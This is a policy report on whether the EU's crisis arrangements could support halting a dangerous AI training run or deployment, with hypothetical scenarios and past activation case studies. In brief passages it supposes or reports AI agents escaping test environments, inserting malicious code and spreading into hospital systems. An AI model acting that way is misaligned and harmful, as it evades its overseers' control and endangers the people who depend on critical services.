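# EU crisis coordination and the solidarity clause in an AI emergency

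## What is an AI emergency, and what crisis arrangements does the EU have?

The European Union (EU) has three general arrangements for crises too large for one member state to handle alone: the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), the Union Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM) and the solidarity clause, which is Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). All three predate ChatGPT and were designed with floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks in mind. It is unclear how any of them would be used if a government wanted to stop a dangerous AI project.

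An AI emergency is a hypothetical event in which an AI system causes, or is credibly about to cause, severe harm across borders, so that governments consider stopping its training or use. They would want to issue a halt order, a legally binding instruction to stop training, running or supplying an AI system. The word "credibly" is important because governments can disagree about harm that has not yet occurred. A blackout is obvious once it happens, but beforehand a government has test results, leaked documents and perhaps a warning from the developer, and other governments can read the same material and remain unconvinced.

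### The institutions and their powers

Two of the EU's main bodies have almost the same name. The European Council consists of the 27 national leaders, its own President (currently António Costa) and the President of the European Commission. It sets the EU's political direction but does not pass laws. The Council of the EU, usually just "the Council", consists of national ministers, with a different set for each subject. It adopts EU laws, in most fields together with the elected European Parliament. It usually decides by qualified majority, which for a Commission proposal requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. A government can therefore be bound by a decision it voted against.

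Member states take turns holding the Presidency, the job of chairing the Council, for six months each. Ireland took over on 1 July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *‘Ready to give our all’* (2026), and Lithuania follows in January 2027, so the chair would change during a crisis that ran over the new year. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, prepares the Council's decisions. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, runs the EU's programmes and enforces many of its rules. Ursula von der Leyen heads the Commission.

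However grave a situation is, these bodies may act only where the treaties give the EU the power to do so. This is the rule of conferral, in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, and it leaves all other powers with the member states. The EU's powers also differ in strength. In a field of shared competence, both the EU and the member states may make binding law, but the states may do so only as far as the EU has not. The single market is the main example. In a field of supporting competence, such as civil protection, the EU may assist the member states, coordinate what they do and add to it, but it may not harmonise their laws, which would mean replacing 27 national rules with one. For example, the EU can help pay for firefighting planes and send them to Greece, but it cannot write Greece's rules on who orders an evacuation.

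An AI emergency is hard to place in this scheme because lawyers could classify the same event in several ways. An AI model on sale in Europe is a product in the single market, where the EU may legislate and already has. A hospital without electricity is a matter for civil protection, where the EU may only help. A model that a hostile state could turn into a weapon involves national security, which the treaties leave to each member state. Much of the argument over who may issue a halt order is about which classification applies.

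### The three arrangements

In a sentence each:

- The IPCR is the Council's set of arrangements for handling a major crisis at political level, with the Presidency in the lead.
- The UCPM is the system through which a stricken country asks for emergency help, such as rescue teams or medicines, and receives it from others.
- The solidarity clause commits the EU and its members to assist a member state after a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster, if that state's political authorities ask.

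The IPCR and the UCPM are in regular use. According to *Crisis response*, a public guide that the Council of the EU last reviewed in April 2026, the IPCR was then fully active for the situation in the Middle East, Russia's war against Ukraine, and migration. The UCPM had been activated more than 800 times since 2001, including 64 times in 2025. The most common causes were disease outbreaks, wildfires, floods, tropical cyclones, earthquakes and conflict. The guide does not list computer system failures among them. It also has no entry for the solidarity clause, the only one of the three arrangements that the treaties set out as a duty to help.

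### Convening, coordinating and binding

People often describe all of this as "EU crisis coordination", and the phrase covers three functions that need separating.

To convene is to bring governments together to share information. They know more afterwards, but convening does not itself stop the source of the danger.

Coordination means getting governments to align decisions that each still makes for itself. It is like neighbours agreeing that each household will close its own valve at six o'clock. Someone who leaves a valve open lets the others down but breaks no law.

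To bind someone is to place a legal duty on them. For example, if a gas inspector with statutory powers orders a household to shut off its supply, an owner who refuses faces a penalty.

A government whose own law gives it no power to stop an AI training run cannot contribute to an agreement to stop such runs together, however willing its ministers are. A halt order also requires a legal duty that ultimately falls on the company or on whoever supplies its computing power. A binding rule that obliges a government to send doctors to its neighbour, for example, does not necessarily oblige any company to switch off a machine.

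### Three scenarios

Three hypothetical cases, A, B and C, illustrate the differences. They vary in whether the harm has happened yet and where the dangerous system runs.

In scenario A, an AI-driven failure has already damaged hospitals or power grids. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, spreads from one company's network into software that hospitals in four countries share. Wards lose their patient records and operating theatres close. Governments need doctors, generators and technicians for the hospitals, and must also stop the copies of the agent that are still running. The EU has long experience of sending people and equipment, but sending them does not stop the agent.

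In Scenario B, a company in one member state is training a new model, which can take weeks or months on thousands of chips, and the training run looks dangerous. Perhaps the company's own tests show the half-trained model breaking out of its test environment, or an employee has passed alarming results to a regulator. The model has not harmed anyone. The state hosting the data centre controls the police, the courts and the power supply. Neighbouring states share the risk but have no authority over the data centre. If the host government thinks the danger is exaggerated, or has put public money into the company, the neighbours' problem is with that government as much as with the company.

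In scenario C, a company runs the dangerous system from outside the EU and people use it inside. A French or Polish halt order can reach customers, local resellers and any servers on national soil, but it has no force at a data centre in Texas. Cutting off European users also does little about a danger that comes from training the system. If France blocks the service and Belgium does not, French users may still reach it through Belgium. The response in scenario C therefore depends heavily on whether the 27 member states act alike.

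Real events could involve more than one of these cases. If nobody stops the run in B, it might go on to cause the damage in A, and investigators of A might trace the system to a server abroad, as in C.

### The political debate of late 2026

EU leaders publicly addressed the dangers of advanced AI twice in the autumn of 2026. On 16 September, von der Leyen gave her State of the Union address, the Commission President's annual speech to the European Parliament on priorities. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) gives the fullest account of its passage on AI. Von der Leyen warned of hacking on an unprecedented level and of models that improve themselves, and pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code. She said that chief executives of the most advanced companies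 "tell us that it is time to slow down ...", and added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." "Self-recursive models" seems to mean systems that help to build better versions of themselves.

Her slogan for this was "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the rate at which the most capable models improve. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*, traces the phrase to a 12 September essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei urged rival laboratories to slow down, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and to seek an exemption from US antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it, arguing that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

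Von der Leyen's promises were modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the official list of the speech's initiatives, has three entries under AI. The Commission would bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". It would continue work with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. It would also present initiatives for industrial AI in fields such as health and transport. The meeting with the laboratories would convene companies instead of governments, and von der Leyen gave no date for it and named no invitees, as Stanciuc noted. It also addresses a different problem from a halt order, which a government needs when a developer refuses to slow down. Pacing depends on developers wanting to slow down, or at least consenting to it.

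Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute criticised the speech for having Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found von der Leyen unusually direct about those risks. But Uuk told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels had still not set firm limits or arranged for outsiders to test the strongest models, and that it lacked "a credible answer to what Europe will do" when nobody can show that humans remain in real control of a system. As an advocate, Uuk can be expected to ask for more, but the Commission's own list supports the last point. It includes "early warning" for AI but nothing about who would act on a warning.

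Von der Leyen also told the Parliament that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it, which Soares and Jahangir call a major shift from the year before. But the more Europe relies on models that others build and run, the more of its AI emergencies will look like scenario C.

The national leaders discussed AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November. Costa had told them that the pace of AI development called for a first dedicated discussion at their level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). The Irish presidency of the Council of the EU's notice, *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, promised open discussion and strategic reflection, so binding decisions could not be expected. The guests were Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, and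 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer who is also among the best-known people worried about the technology. Hinton was due to cover safety, cybersecurity, employment and the wider effects on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026).

Competitiveness came first on the Dublin summit's agenda, even though the meeting followed a year of incidents with rogue AI agents, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also came first in the results. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation, and that von der Leyen described plans for seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for advanced models, with about €30 billion in funding. The plan had stalled in a dispute over the EU's next long-term budget. If the centres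 are built, more large training runs will take place in the EU, where a member state's courts have jurisdiction over them and scenario B becomes possible. On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation on AI governance, and said that the EU would return to the subject in February 2027. In a speech in early December, he named steering technological change as one of EU leaders' three main responsibilities, and spoke of jobs, democracy and Europe's social model (The Brussels Times, *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns*, 2026).

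Neither the September pledges nor the press accounts of Dublin include an official statement of what the EU would do in an AI emergency, though the Commission or national ministries may have unpublished plans. The closest item in the European Commission's September list is a proposed Emergency Security Protocol, which appears under security, not AI. It is modelled on NATO's Article 4, which lets an ally that feels threatened call the others into consultation. Any member state could trigger the protocol, and all 27 would then convene "to shape a coordinated European response". The Commission's short description doesn't mention any power to issue orders.

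## How does the Council's political crisis response work?

The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018) sets out the IPCR's rules in only seven pages of the EU's Official Journal. The rules cover who starts the procedure, who attends the meetings and who writes the reports.

### Origins

The EU created its first procedure of this kind, the emergency and crisis coordination arrangements (CCA), after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Madrid and London bombings and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. The Council of the European Union's *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)* dates their adoption to 2006, while *The European Union Integrated Political Crisis Response Arrangements* (de Miguel Beriain, Atienza-Macías and Armaza Armaza, 2015) places their formal approval at a meeting of justice and home affairs ministers in early December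 2005. Annual exercises began in 2006 and exposed problems with the contact lists and confusion over how support staff, a special steering group and Coreper divided the work.

*The IPCR arrangements* (2015), a brief from the EU Institute for Security Studies, reports that critics thought the CCA too complex and too hard to use outside a "doomsday" scenario. Governments never activated it in full, but they used it three times to share information, after the 2008 Mumbai attacks, the 2010 Haiti earthquake and the eruption of an Icelandic volcano that same year.

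The Council approved the replacement, the IPCR, on 25 June 2013. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues explain that its designers left out fixed thresholds and special-purpose groups and gave a larger role to Coreper, whose ambassadors already meet every week.

The 2018 Decision turned these arrangements into a legal act. Its legal basis is a provision of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/415/EU* (2014), which governs how the EU carries out the solidarity clause and allows the Council to adapt the IPCR. The IPCR is therefore legally based on the solidarity clause, but the Presidency may use it even when nobody has invoked the clause.

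### What counts as a crisis

Under Article 3 of the 2018 Decision, a crisis is "a situation of such a wide-ranging impact or political significance" that it needs timely coordination and response at EU political level. The 2014 Decision's definition is almost the same, but begins with "a disaster or terrorist attack" instead of "a situation". With that change, the Council removed any need to name the type of hazard, so a rogue AI agent can qualify as easily as a flood, even before anyone decides whether it is a faulty product, a cyberattack or a threat to national security.

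A situation can qualify through either wide-ranging impact or political significance. The hospital failures of scenario A clearly have a wide-ranging impact. The alarming training run of scenario B has had none so far, but it could qualify through its political significance alone. A loose precedent is the Belgian Presidency's activation of the IPCR in April 2024 over foreign interference in European elections that were still six weeks away.

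The definition of "response" fits scenario B less well. A response is any action taken in a crisis "to address its adverse consequences", whereas a government that stops a training run is trying to prevent them. A minister who wanted to keep a halt off the agenda could raise this objection, but it is probably weak. The 2014 text referred to "immediate adverse consequences", and the Council dropped "immediate" in 2018. Article 8 also requires analysis of how a situation may develop, which would be of little use if ministers could discuss only damage already done.

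### Who can activate it

The Presidency decides whether to activate the IPCR, without a vote. Any member state may invite it to do so, but it may decline. Before deciding, it must consult the Commission and the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy and heads its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS). It also consults the affected member states "as appropriate". None of them has a veto, so in scenario B the Presidency could activate the IPCR even if the government hosting the training run objected.

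However, the host might hold the Presidency, and would then decide whether the EU treats events at the host's own data centre as a crisis. Article 4 partly addresses this by letting the Council's General Secretariat (its permanent staff), the Commission and the EEAS agree to start the IPCR for information sharing only. They must consult the Presidency but do not need its approval. They cannot fully activate the IPCR, and the Presidency can later end this limited activation after consulting them.

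When a member state invokes the solidarity clause, the Presidency no longer decides whether to activate the IPCR. It must do so immediately and in full, and it cannot scale the response down until the invocation ends.

### Monitoring, information sharing and full activation

The Council of the European Union's *How the IPCR crisis response mechanism works*, a public explainer, lists three modes, but in law there are two because the lowest, monitoring, does not count as activation.

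| Level | Who can start it | What governments get |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring page | The General Secretariat, with the Presidency's agreement | A shared web page for reports that already exist |
| Information-sharing mode | The Presidency, or the General Secretariat, Commission and EEAS together | A crisis page, ISAA reports and, if the Presidency wants them, roundtables to assess the situation |
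| Full activation | The Presidency, which has no choice after an invocation of the solidarity clause | All of the above, plus roundtables that draft proposals for action |

A member state, the Commission or the EEAS can ask for a monitoring page. This would suit the early days of scenario B, when one regulator holds a worrying test report and others want to read it. Officials could post the report there without committing the Council to a response. If the report alarmed enough people, the Presidency could move to information sharing, and a roundtable could then consider whether full activation was needed.

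Presidencies can also lower the response level. When information sharing on a hantavirus outbreak ended on 3 July 2026, officials opened a monitoring page for the remaining reports, according to the Council of the European Union. For years, the Council had no settled procedure for winding down a response. Its *Roadmap on strengthening crisis anticipation, preparedness and response in the Council* (2022) listed creating one among the remaining tasks, along with updating operating procedures that dated from 2015.

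### The tools

The Presidency chairs the roundtable, an informal crisis meeting. It always invites the Commission, the EEAS and the office of the European Council's President, and can also invite affected member states, outside experts, international organisations and non-EU countries. Presidencies can hold political roundtables with ambassadors and technical ones with specialists, as EUISS explains. In an AI emergency, a Presidency might invite the developer's engineers, an independent testing institute or, in scenario C, US officials, but the Decision does not oblige invitees to answer questions.

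ISAA reports give everyone a common account of the situation. The Commission's departments and the EEAS write them, following guidance from the Presidency on what ministers need to know. A report combines the current facts, existing analysis by EU bodies and governments, the measures they have taken or plan to take, and the likely course of events. For governments considering halt orders, the list of measures may be the most useful part. A minister might learn that nine member states have blocked a system, six are preparing to, and twelve lack the legal power.

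The Commission and the EEAS must produce these reports with their existing staff and equipment. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues considered the lack of resources one of the IPCR's greatest weaknesses. They also pointed to its dependence on information from the Commission, which does not always engage fully when it thinks its own systems are enough, and from national agencies that may be poorly coordinated with their country's representatives in Brussels. These were predictions, since they were writing before any Presidency had activated the IPCR. But the lack of resources would matter a lot in an AI emergency, because the quality of the reports would depend on the specialists the Commission already employed to interpret a model's test results.

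Officials exchange documents on a protected web platform run by the General Secretariat. Only people designated by governments and EU bodies can use it, and nobody may share its contents with outsiders without Coreper's explicit permission. Even the non-EU countries in the Schengen border-free area, which attended almost every roundtable, had no access to the platform in late 2022, according to the Council's roadmap.

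The remaining tool is a contact point, run by the Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC), that national authorities can reach at any hour once the IPCR is active. In the *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025), the Commission and the High Representative argued that both the IPCR and the ERCC needed upgrading, and announced an EU crisis coordination hub within the ERCC. The hub's staff are to help the departments in charge of each policy field "without taking over sectoral responsibilities". Ministers may get better analysis, but the plan does not give the hub authority over national regulators or companies.

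### From roundtable to Council

Suppose that in scenario C the Dutch government wants all 27 member states to order internet providers and resellers of a foreign AI system to cut it off at six o'clock on Friday evening. It invites the Presidency to activate the IPCR in full. The Presidency agrees, informs the European Parliament, and tells Coreper what is happening and how it intends to proceed. It also asks that the ISAA report list the national authorities that have the power to issue such an order.

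The next step is a roundtable, where participants "prepare, develop and update draft proposals for action" under Article 7. They might propose moving the deadline to Sunday, exempting hospitals that depend on the system, or using the same wording for the orders in every country. They cannot adopt the plan themselves, but the Presidency can put their proposals to the Council.

The draft goes to Coreper, where ambassadors speak on instructions from their capitals. Coreper oversees the process by default, and the Presidency can send particular points to the Council's specialised working groups. In a very grave crisis, the proposals may go straight to ministers, according to EUISS, and Article 13 allows for cases where national leaders have to decide in the European Council.

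The ministers' options for the draft depend on law outside the 2018 Decision. They can adopt conclusions, a written political statement that their governments intend to act on Friday at six. Each government then needs authority under its own law to give the order. If Belgium endorses the conclusions and then does nothing, it will be embarrassed but will not have breached the 2018 Decision.

Alternatively, the ministers can adopt a binding act if a treaty article allows it. In most fields, the Commission must first propose the act. The treaty article also determines the voting rule and whether Parliament must agree. Activating the IPCR does not change these requirements. Invoking the solidarity clause does not change them either, because under the 2014 Decision any new legal acts must still follow "the relevant provisions of the Treaties".

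Under Article 1, the IPCR is to give the Council the tools "to decide on the handling of the response of the Union". This phrase is hard to read as permission for the Council to order a halt, though a government might read it that way. It concerns the EU's own response, and the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Decision require respect for the competences of the member states. In any case, an implementing decision could not create such a power under the rule of conferral.

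### Duties under the Decision

Most of the duties in the 2018 Decision fall on institutions in Brussels. For example, the Presidency must keep Coreper informed, and the Commission and the EEAS must supply analysis for as long as the activation lasts. Member states need only "endeavour" to support the ISAA work and contribute relevant information in time. Under the 2014 Decision, the reports draw on contributions "voluntarily made available". Crisis exercises are also optional for governments. The 2018 Decision places no duties on companies and contains no penalties.

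The word "endeavour" may still have some legal force. The EU treaties oblige member states to cooperate sincerely with the EU and with one another, and a lawyer could argue that a government that ignored every request in a grave emergency had breached that obligation. But a court would have to decide, probably long after the emergency was over.

Article 1(4) adds that the arrangements "shall not replace or duplicate existing Union mechanisms". For AI, this means regulators keep their own powers. Ministers at a roundtable cannot use the Commission's powers over AI companies or transfer a national regulator's powers to the Presidency. A regulator that already has the power to restrict a model can therefore act immediately, without waiting for the IPCR, even if the Presidency refuses to activate it.

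### Secret evidence

A government may also refuse to share what it knows. Under Article 346 TFEU, which the 2018 Decision repeats, no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure "contrary to the essential interests of its security". The EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether a government has misused this exemption, but a lawsuit would almost certainly take longer than a training run of a few weeks.

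This exemption matters more for an AI system than for a flood, because the key facts may exist only in a developer's test results or an intelligence agency's files. If the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a full account of the danger could help an attacker, so a government would have good reason to withhold some of it. The government hosting the run in scenario B would probably hold the best evidence, and might also have the strongest motive to withhold it if it had invested in the company or wanted the model for its own armed forces.

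Commercial secrets raise a separate problem. Article 346 protects a state's security, so a government cannot rely on it just to spare a company embarrassment. But the government may not have the company's data, and the 2018 Decision gives no one the power to demand it. A regulator would have to obtain the test results under some other law, which may limit what it can pass on. EU officials also have a treaty duty to protect business secrets. The developer itself would often be the quickest source, if it chose to cooperate.

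Even when a government is willing to share, the web platform can carry classified documents only up to "EU Restricted", the lowest of the EU's four classification levels. Anything above that must go through other approved channels. After a terrorist attack, the 2014 Decision also keeps intelligence assessments separate from the ISAA reports. The EU's office for such material is the Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity, which the European Commission describes as the single point of entry for member states' intelligence.

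Ministers could therefore still learn about a dangerous model despite secrecy, but some might know more than others. For example, the ISAA report might describe a training run in general terms, while three governments have seen the full test results through their intelligence services. Those three might press for a halt within days, and the other 24 would have to decide whether to support it without having seen the results.

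## What did the Council's crisis response achieve when it was used?

Since the Council created the IPCR in 2013, Presidencies have activated it for seven crises, according to the Council's public list. They placed an eighth event, the 2026 Ebola outbreak, under monitoring only.

| Event | Mode | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Migration and refugees | Information sharing, then full | October 2015; full since November 2015 |
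| COVID-19 | Information sharing, then full | Full from 2 March 2020; ended 4 May 2023 |
| Russia's war against Ukraine | Full | Since 27 February 2022 |
| Earthquake in Türkiye and Syria | Full | February to 2 May 2023 |
| Situation in the Middle East | Monitoring, then full | 16 October 2023; full since 19 October 2023 |
| Foreign interference in the European elections | Information sharing, then monitoring | 24 April to 25 June 2024; monitoring until June 2025 |
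| Hantavirus outbreak | Information sharing, then monitoring | Mid-May to 3 July 2026; monitoring since then |
| Ebola outbreak | Monitoring | Since 1 June 2026 |

The list was current in early October 2026, and no Presidency seems to have announced a new activation in the two months since. No entry concerns a dangerous or failing AI system, despite the year's incidents with rogue AI agents. The nearest case is the 2024 elections, because national leaders worried beforehand about disinformation made with AI.

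Outsiders cannot easily judge what the activations achieved because the ISAA reports and roundtable discussions are confidential. Even the Council of the EU's *Presentation on the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) activities* (2026), prepared for a working party in February, is marked LIMITE, which means the Council does not release it to the general public. Outsiders can still compare when the IPCR was activated, when an EU institution adopted a binding measure, and what governments did next.

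### Migration

The EU made its most forceful decisions of the migration crisis before the IPCR was activated. On 14 and 22 September 2015, the Council ordered the relocation of up to 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. It adopted the second decision, which covered 120,000 of them, by qualified majority against the votes of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. The Council acted under Article 78(3) TFEU, which allows temporary measures when a sudden inflow of people causes an emergency. Luxembourg, which held the Presidency and chaired both votes, first activated the IPCR in October.

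The decisions legally bound even the governments that had voted against them, but the results were poor. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, counted about 34,700 relocations in a 2019 report. It attributed the low number largely to the Italian and Greek authorities, which had lacked the capacity to identify and register enough eligible people. Hungary and Poland also openly refused to take anyone, and a court ruled against them only in 2020, after the scheme had expired.

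The IPCR was in full mode for nearly all of this time. Ministers had regular reports and a place to discuss them, so they almost certainly knew about the shortfall, but knowing did not make a reluctant government accept anyone. In fairness, the IPCR also had other work to do, such as tracking how many people were moving along each route and which border posts needed help. Successive Presidencies have kept it in full mode for eleven years, presumably because they find it useful, though this makes it closer to a standing forum than to an emergency measure.

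### COVID-19

The Croatian Presidency moved the IPCR to full mode on 2 March 2020. Over the next few weeks, more than a dozen governments reintroduced checks at borders inside the Schengen area, and queues of lorries built up at several crossings. The governments did not need permission, because the Schengen rules let a government facing an urgent threat bring back border checks immediately and notify the others. A 2022 European Court of Auditors report on free movement during the pandemic found that governments had acted largely without coordination, despite the Commission's efforts.

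Governments did coordinate one measure quickly. On 17 March, national leaders agreed by video conference to restrict non-essential travel into the EU, a day after the Commission suggested it. Each government then applied the restriction under its own law. This was successful coordination, but the agreement came from the European Council, not from an IPCR roundtable.

The clearest example of binding law in the early pandemic is the EU's control on exports of protective equipment. Germany and France had restricted exports of masks even to other member states, and a request from Italy had gone unanswered. On 14 March, the Commission adopted a regulation that required companies to obtain official authorisation before exporting protective equipment from the EU. The regulation imposed a duty directly on companies, as a halt order would. The Commission could adopt it within days because a 2015 trade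 regulation already gave it an emergency power over exports. Information from the IPCR may have helped the Commission see how serious the shortage was, but the IPCR did not give it the power to act.

In December 2020, the IPCR convened governments within a day, which is quick by EU standards, but the national decisions it had to align were already in force. Britain had reported a new coronavirus variant that spread more easily, and on 20 December several member states banned flights from the country. Germany, which then held the Council Presidency, called an IPCR meeting for the next morning. On 22 December, the Commission recommended that governments lift blanket bans so that essential travel could continue, with testing where needed. Spain and some others kept restrictions into January.

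Longer-lasting agreements took much more time. The Council adopted common criteria for travel restrictions in October 2020, seven months after the first border closures, and only as a recommendation. The binding regulation on the EU's COVID certificate followed in June 2021. The October criteria depended on comparable infection figures from every country, which gives some support to the idea that shared information helps countries agree on common rules. But agreement at this pace could come too late in scenario B, where the training run might last only weeks.

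### Ukraine

The French Presidency activated the IPCR in full on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia's full-scale invasion. On 4 March, the Council adopted a decision giving temporary protection to people who fled Ukraine. This protection includes the right to live and work in an EU country without going through an individual asylum procedure. The decision bound every member state except Denmark, which has an opt-out in this field.

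Only five days separated the two steps, which makes this the best case for the view that the IPCR makes binding acts possible. However, a 2001 directive already set out what temporary protection involves and allowed the Council to start it by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission. On 27 February, the day of the activation, interior ministers had also shown broad support for using the directive, when the IPCR could not yet have contributed much.

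The same directive was available in late 2015, when the IPCR was in full mode over migration, but the Commission did not propose using it. The law and the level of crisis response were the same in 2022, when the outcome was the opposite. The difference was most likely political, because governments agreed in 2022 about who the refugees were and why they had come, but had not agreed in 2015.

Other binding measures also originated outside the IPCR. The Council adopted its first two packages of sanctions over the invasion before the IPCR was activated, and the energy regulations later that year were based on a separate treaty article. The IPCR probably helped more after the protection decision, when governments needed to know how many people were arriving and which countries were running out of housing for them.

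### The 2024 European elections

The European elections of 6 to 9 June 2024 are the best documented case and the one most closely related to AI. On 16 April, after several countries had discovered early interference, the leaders of Belgium and the Czech Republic sent a letter asking for new EU sanctions (Payne, *Belgium, Czech Republic seek sanctions for Russian interference in EU elections*). The next day, the European Council (2024) pledged to contain the risks from disinformation, "including through artificial intelligence", and from foreign interference, and invited EU institutions and national authorities to cooperate.

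Belgium held the Presidency, and its prime minister, Alexander De Croo, said the IPCR would be used to counter foreign interference in elections. He wanted to take stock of disinformation campaigns often, share the findings with member states and "work with national judicial authorities to take action", according to Belga News Agency's *EU sets up temporary task force to combat foreign interference in elections*. Agence Europe reported that another aim was to follow national investigations into whether Russia had corrupted candidates, notably from far-right parties in Germany.

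The Presidency activated the IPCR on 24 April, but only in its information-sharing mode, which suited the first two of De Croo's aims. This mode could keep officials informed about the corruption investigations, but prosecutors still had to act under national law.

The European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) is the fullest official account of the results. The Commission credits the IPCR with helping governments and EU institutions exchange information and with providing swift updates on the situation. In an accompanying staff document, it adds that the activation helped detect and counter foreign manipulation, but gives no example of a campaign that officials found or stopped because of it. The Commission was assessing its own work, since it also coordinated the exchange of information.

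Some of the evidence is circular. In October 2024, the European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024) cited the activation as confirmation that threat levels had been high, and the later staff document cites it as confirmation that the volume of manipulation had increased. But the Presidency decided on the activation six weeks before the vote, so the decision is evidence that the Presidency was worried, not that events proved it right.

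The EU's diplomatic service also detected 42 incidents linked to Russian manipulation, peaking during the voting days. Fact-checkers estimated that the share of disinformation that was about the EU rose from 5% in January to 15% in May. The European Commission nevertheless recorded no incident capable of disrupting the elections, and treated this as showing that the EU was prepared. Preparedness may explain the lack of disruption, but the attacks may also have been too weak to matter, and nobody has published an analysis that separates the two explanations.

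AI played a small part. In the weeks before the vote, about 4% of the disinformation that fact-checkers examined contained AI-generated material, slightly less than in the months before. Researchers and campaign groups found at least 131 uses of undeclared AI-generated content, many of them by national parties in France, Belgium and Italy. Most of the material was crude, and convincing deepfakes were rare. Image and video tools have improved much since then, so the low figures are weak evidence about future elections, and weaker still about AI systems that act on their own.

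#### What bound the platforms

Companies' legal duties came from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It obliges the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections, whether or not the IPCR is active. The Commission used it to open formal proceedings against X and Meta, and asked six platforms and two search engines for information about the risks of generative AI. The case against X began in December 2023. The case against Meta began six days after the IPCR activation, probably too soon for the activation to have prompted it.

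Platforms had also made voluntary commitments, and there are figures on how they responded. Fact-checkers and civil society groups sent platforms 18 warnings about urgent threats to the elections through a special channel, and the platforms acted on 12, according to the European Commission. Platforms did not visibly respond to 45% of a wider sample of 1,321 posts that fact-checkers had judged to be disinformation. The Commission has published no comparable figures for the IPCR.

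The Council took two relevant steps during the activation. On 17 May, it agreed to use its sanctions powers to impose a binding ban on broadcasts by four outlets it accused of spreading Russian propaganda. On 21 May, it approved its *Council conclusions on democratic resilience* (2024), a non-binding political statement on protecting elections from foreign interference. IPCR reports may have informed both steps, but Belgium and the Czech Republic had asked for sanctions before the activation.

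Governments exchanged information about the elections through several channels. National election officials had their own network, the diplomatic service operated an alert system, and the EU institutions held separate coordination meetings. According to the European Commission's *Eighth progress report on the implementation of the 2016 Joint framework* (2024), the EU's analysts of hybrid threats, which combine methods such as cyberattacks and disinformation, met national intelligence services in April 2024 and covered the elections in their own intelligence reports. With so many channels, it is hard to tell what any government learned from the IPCR that it would not have learned elsewhere. The IPCR's particular advantage was probably access to ambassadors, who could raise a problem with their capitals faster than a network of specialists could.

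The Belgian Presidency ended information sharing on 25 June 2024 but kept the subject under monitoring. Poland's Presidency closed it a year later.

### How readily Presidencies activate it

The hantavirus case of 2026 shows that a Presidency will use the IPCR for a threat that experts consider small. Cyprus activated information sharing in mid-May even though the EU's disease agency rated the risk to the general population as very low, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus activates EU's crisis response mechanism over hantavirus* (2026). LaPresse's *Hantavirus EU presidency activates monitoring device* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described the step as a precaution. This is encouraging for scenario B, although a test result from an AI laboratory may be harder to agree on than a count of infections.

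The practical advice on hantavirus came from the EU's Health Security Committee. ESWI's *Hantavirus outbreak 2026* (2026) records that the committee adopted recommendations on how to manage passengers after their return home on 11 May, before the IPCR was activated. The IPCR could then circulate the work of an existing expert body.

Presidencies can also raise the level quickly. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, Spain opened monitoring on 16 October and moved to full activation three days later. After the earthquake in Türkiye and Syria in February 2023, Sweden went directly to full activation to coordinate the EU's support, and ended it in May. Both events took place outside the EU, so the location of the servers in scenario C would not rule out activation.

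### How much did the IPCR add?

No binding act is publicly known to have begun as a proposal from an IPCR roundtable. The Council adopted the relocation decisions without the IPCR, and the export rule, temporary protection and the duties on platforms all depended on laws that were already in force. Critics can say that the IPCR produces only reports. Supporters can say that its shared information and regular meetings made later binding acts possible, though the dates weaken the stronger version of that claim.

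The critics' account is also too harsh. The December 2020 meeting brought governments together within a day of their flight bans, and such contact can matter even when it produces no document. A minister might drop a plan after hearing how it would affect a neighbouring country. Such successes would leave almost no public trace, so the published record probably understates what the IPCR does. The IPCR seems to help governments act together when they already broadly agree and have the law they need, but it has done much less when either was missing.

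The EU's reforms after the pandemic are consistent with this. In November 2021, the Council called for crisis measures affecting the single market to be "temporary, proportionate and fully coordinated", according to the Council of the EU's *How the EU responds to crises and builds resilience*. The EU then passed laws on health threats and, in 2024, on emergencies in the single market. Lawmakers wrote the new powers into those laws rather than giving the IPCR authority to issue orders.

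The same problem has come up again with von der Leyen's proposed Emergency Security Protocol. EUISS's *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (2026) argues that calling governments together quickly will work only if they have planned beforehand, assess threats jointly and can choose from responses of increasing strength. The 2022 temporary protection decision had that kind of preparation, because the directive already specified what governments would have to do once ministers agreed to act.

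## How would news of an AI emergency reach EU ministers?

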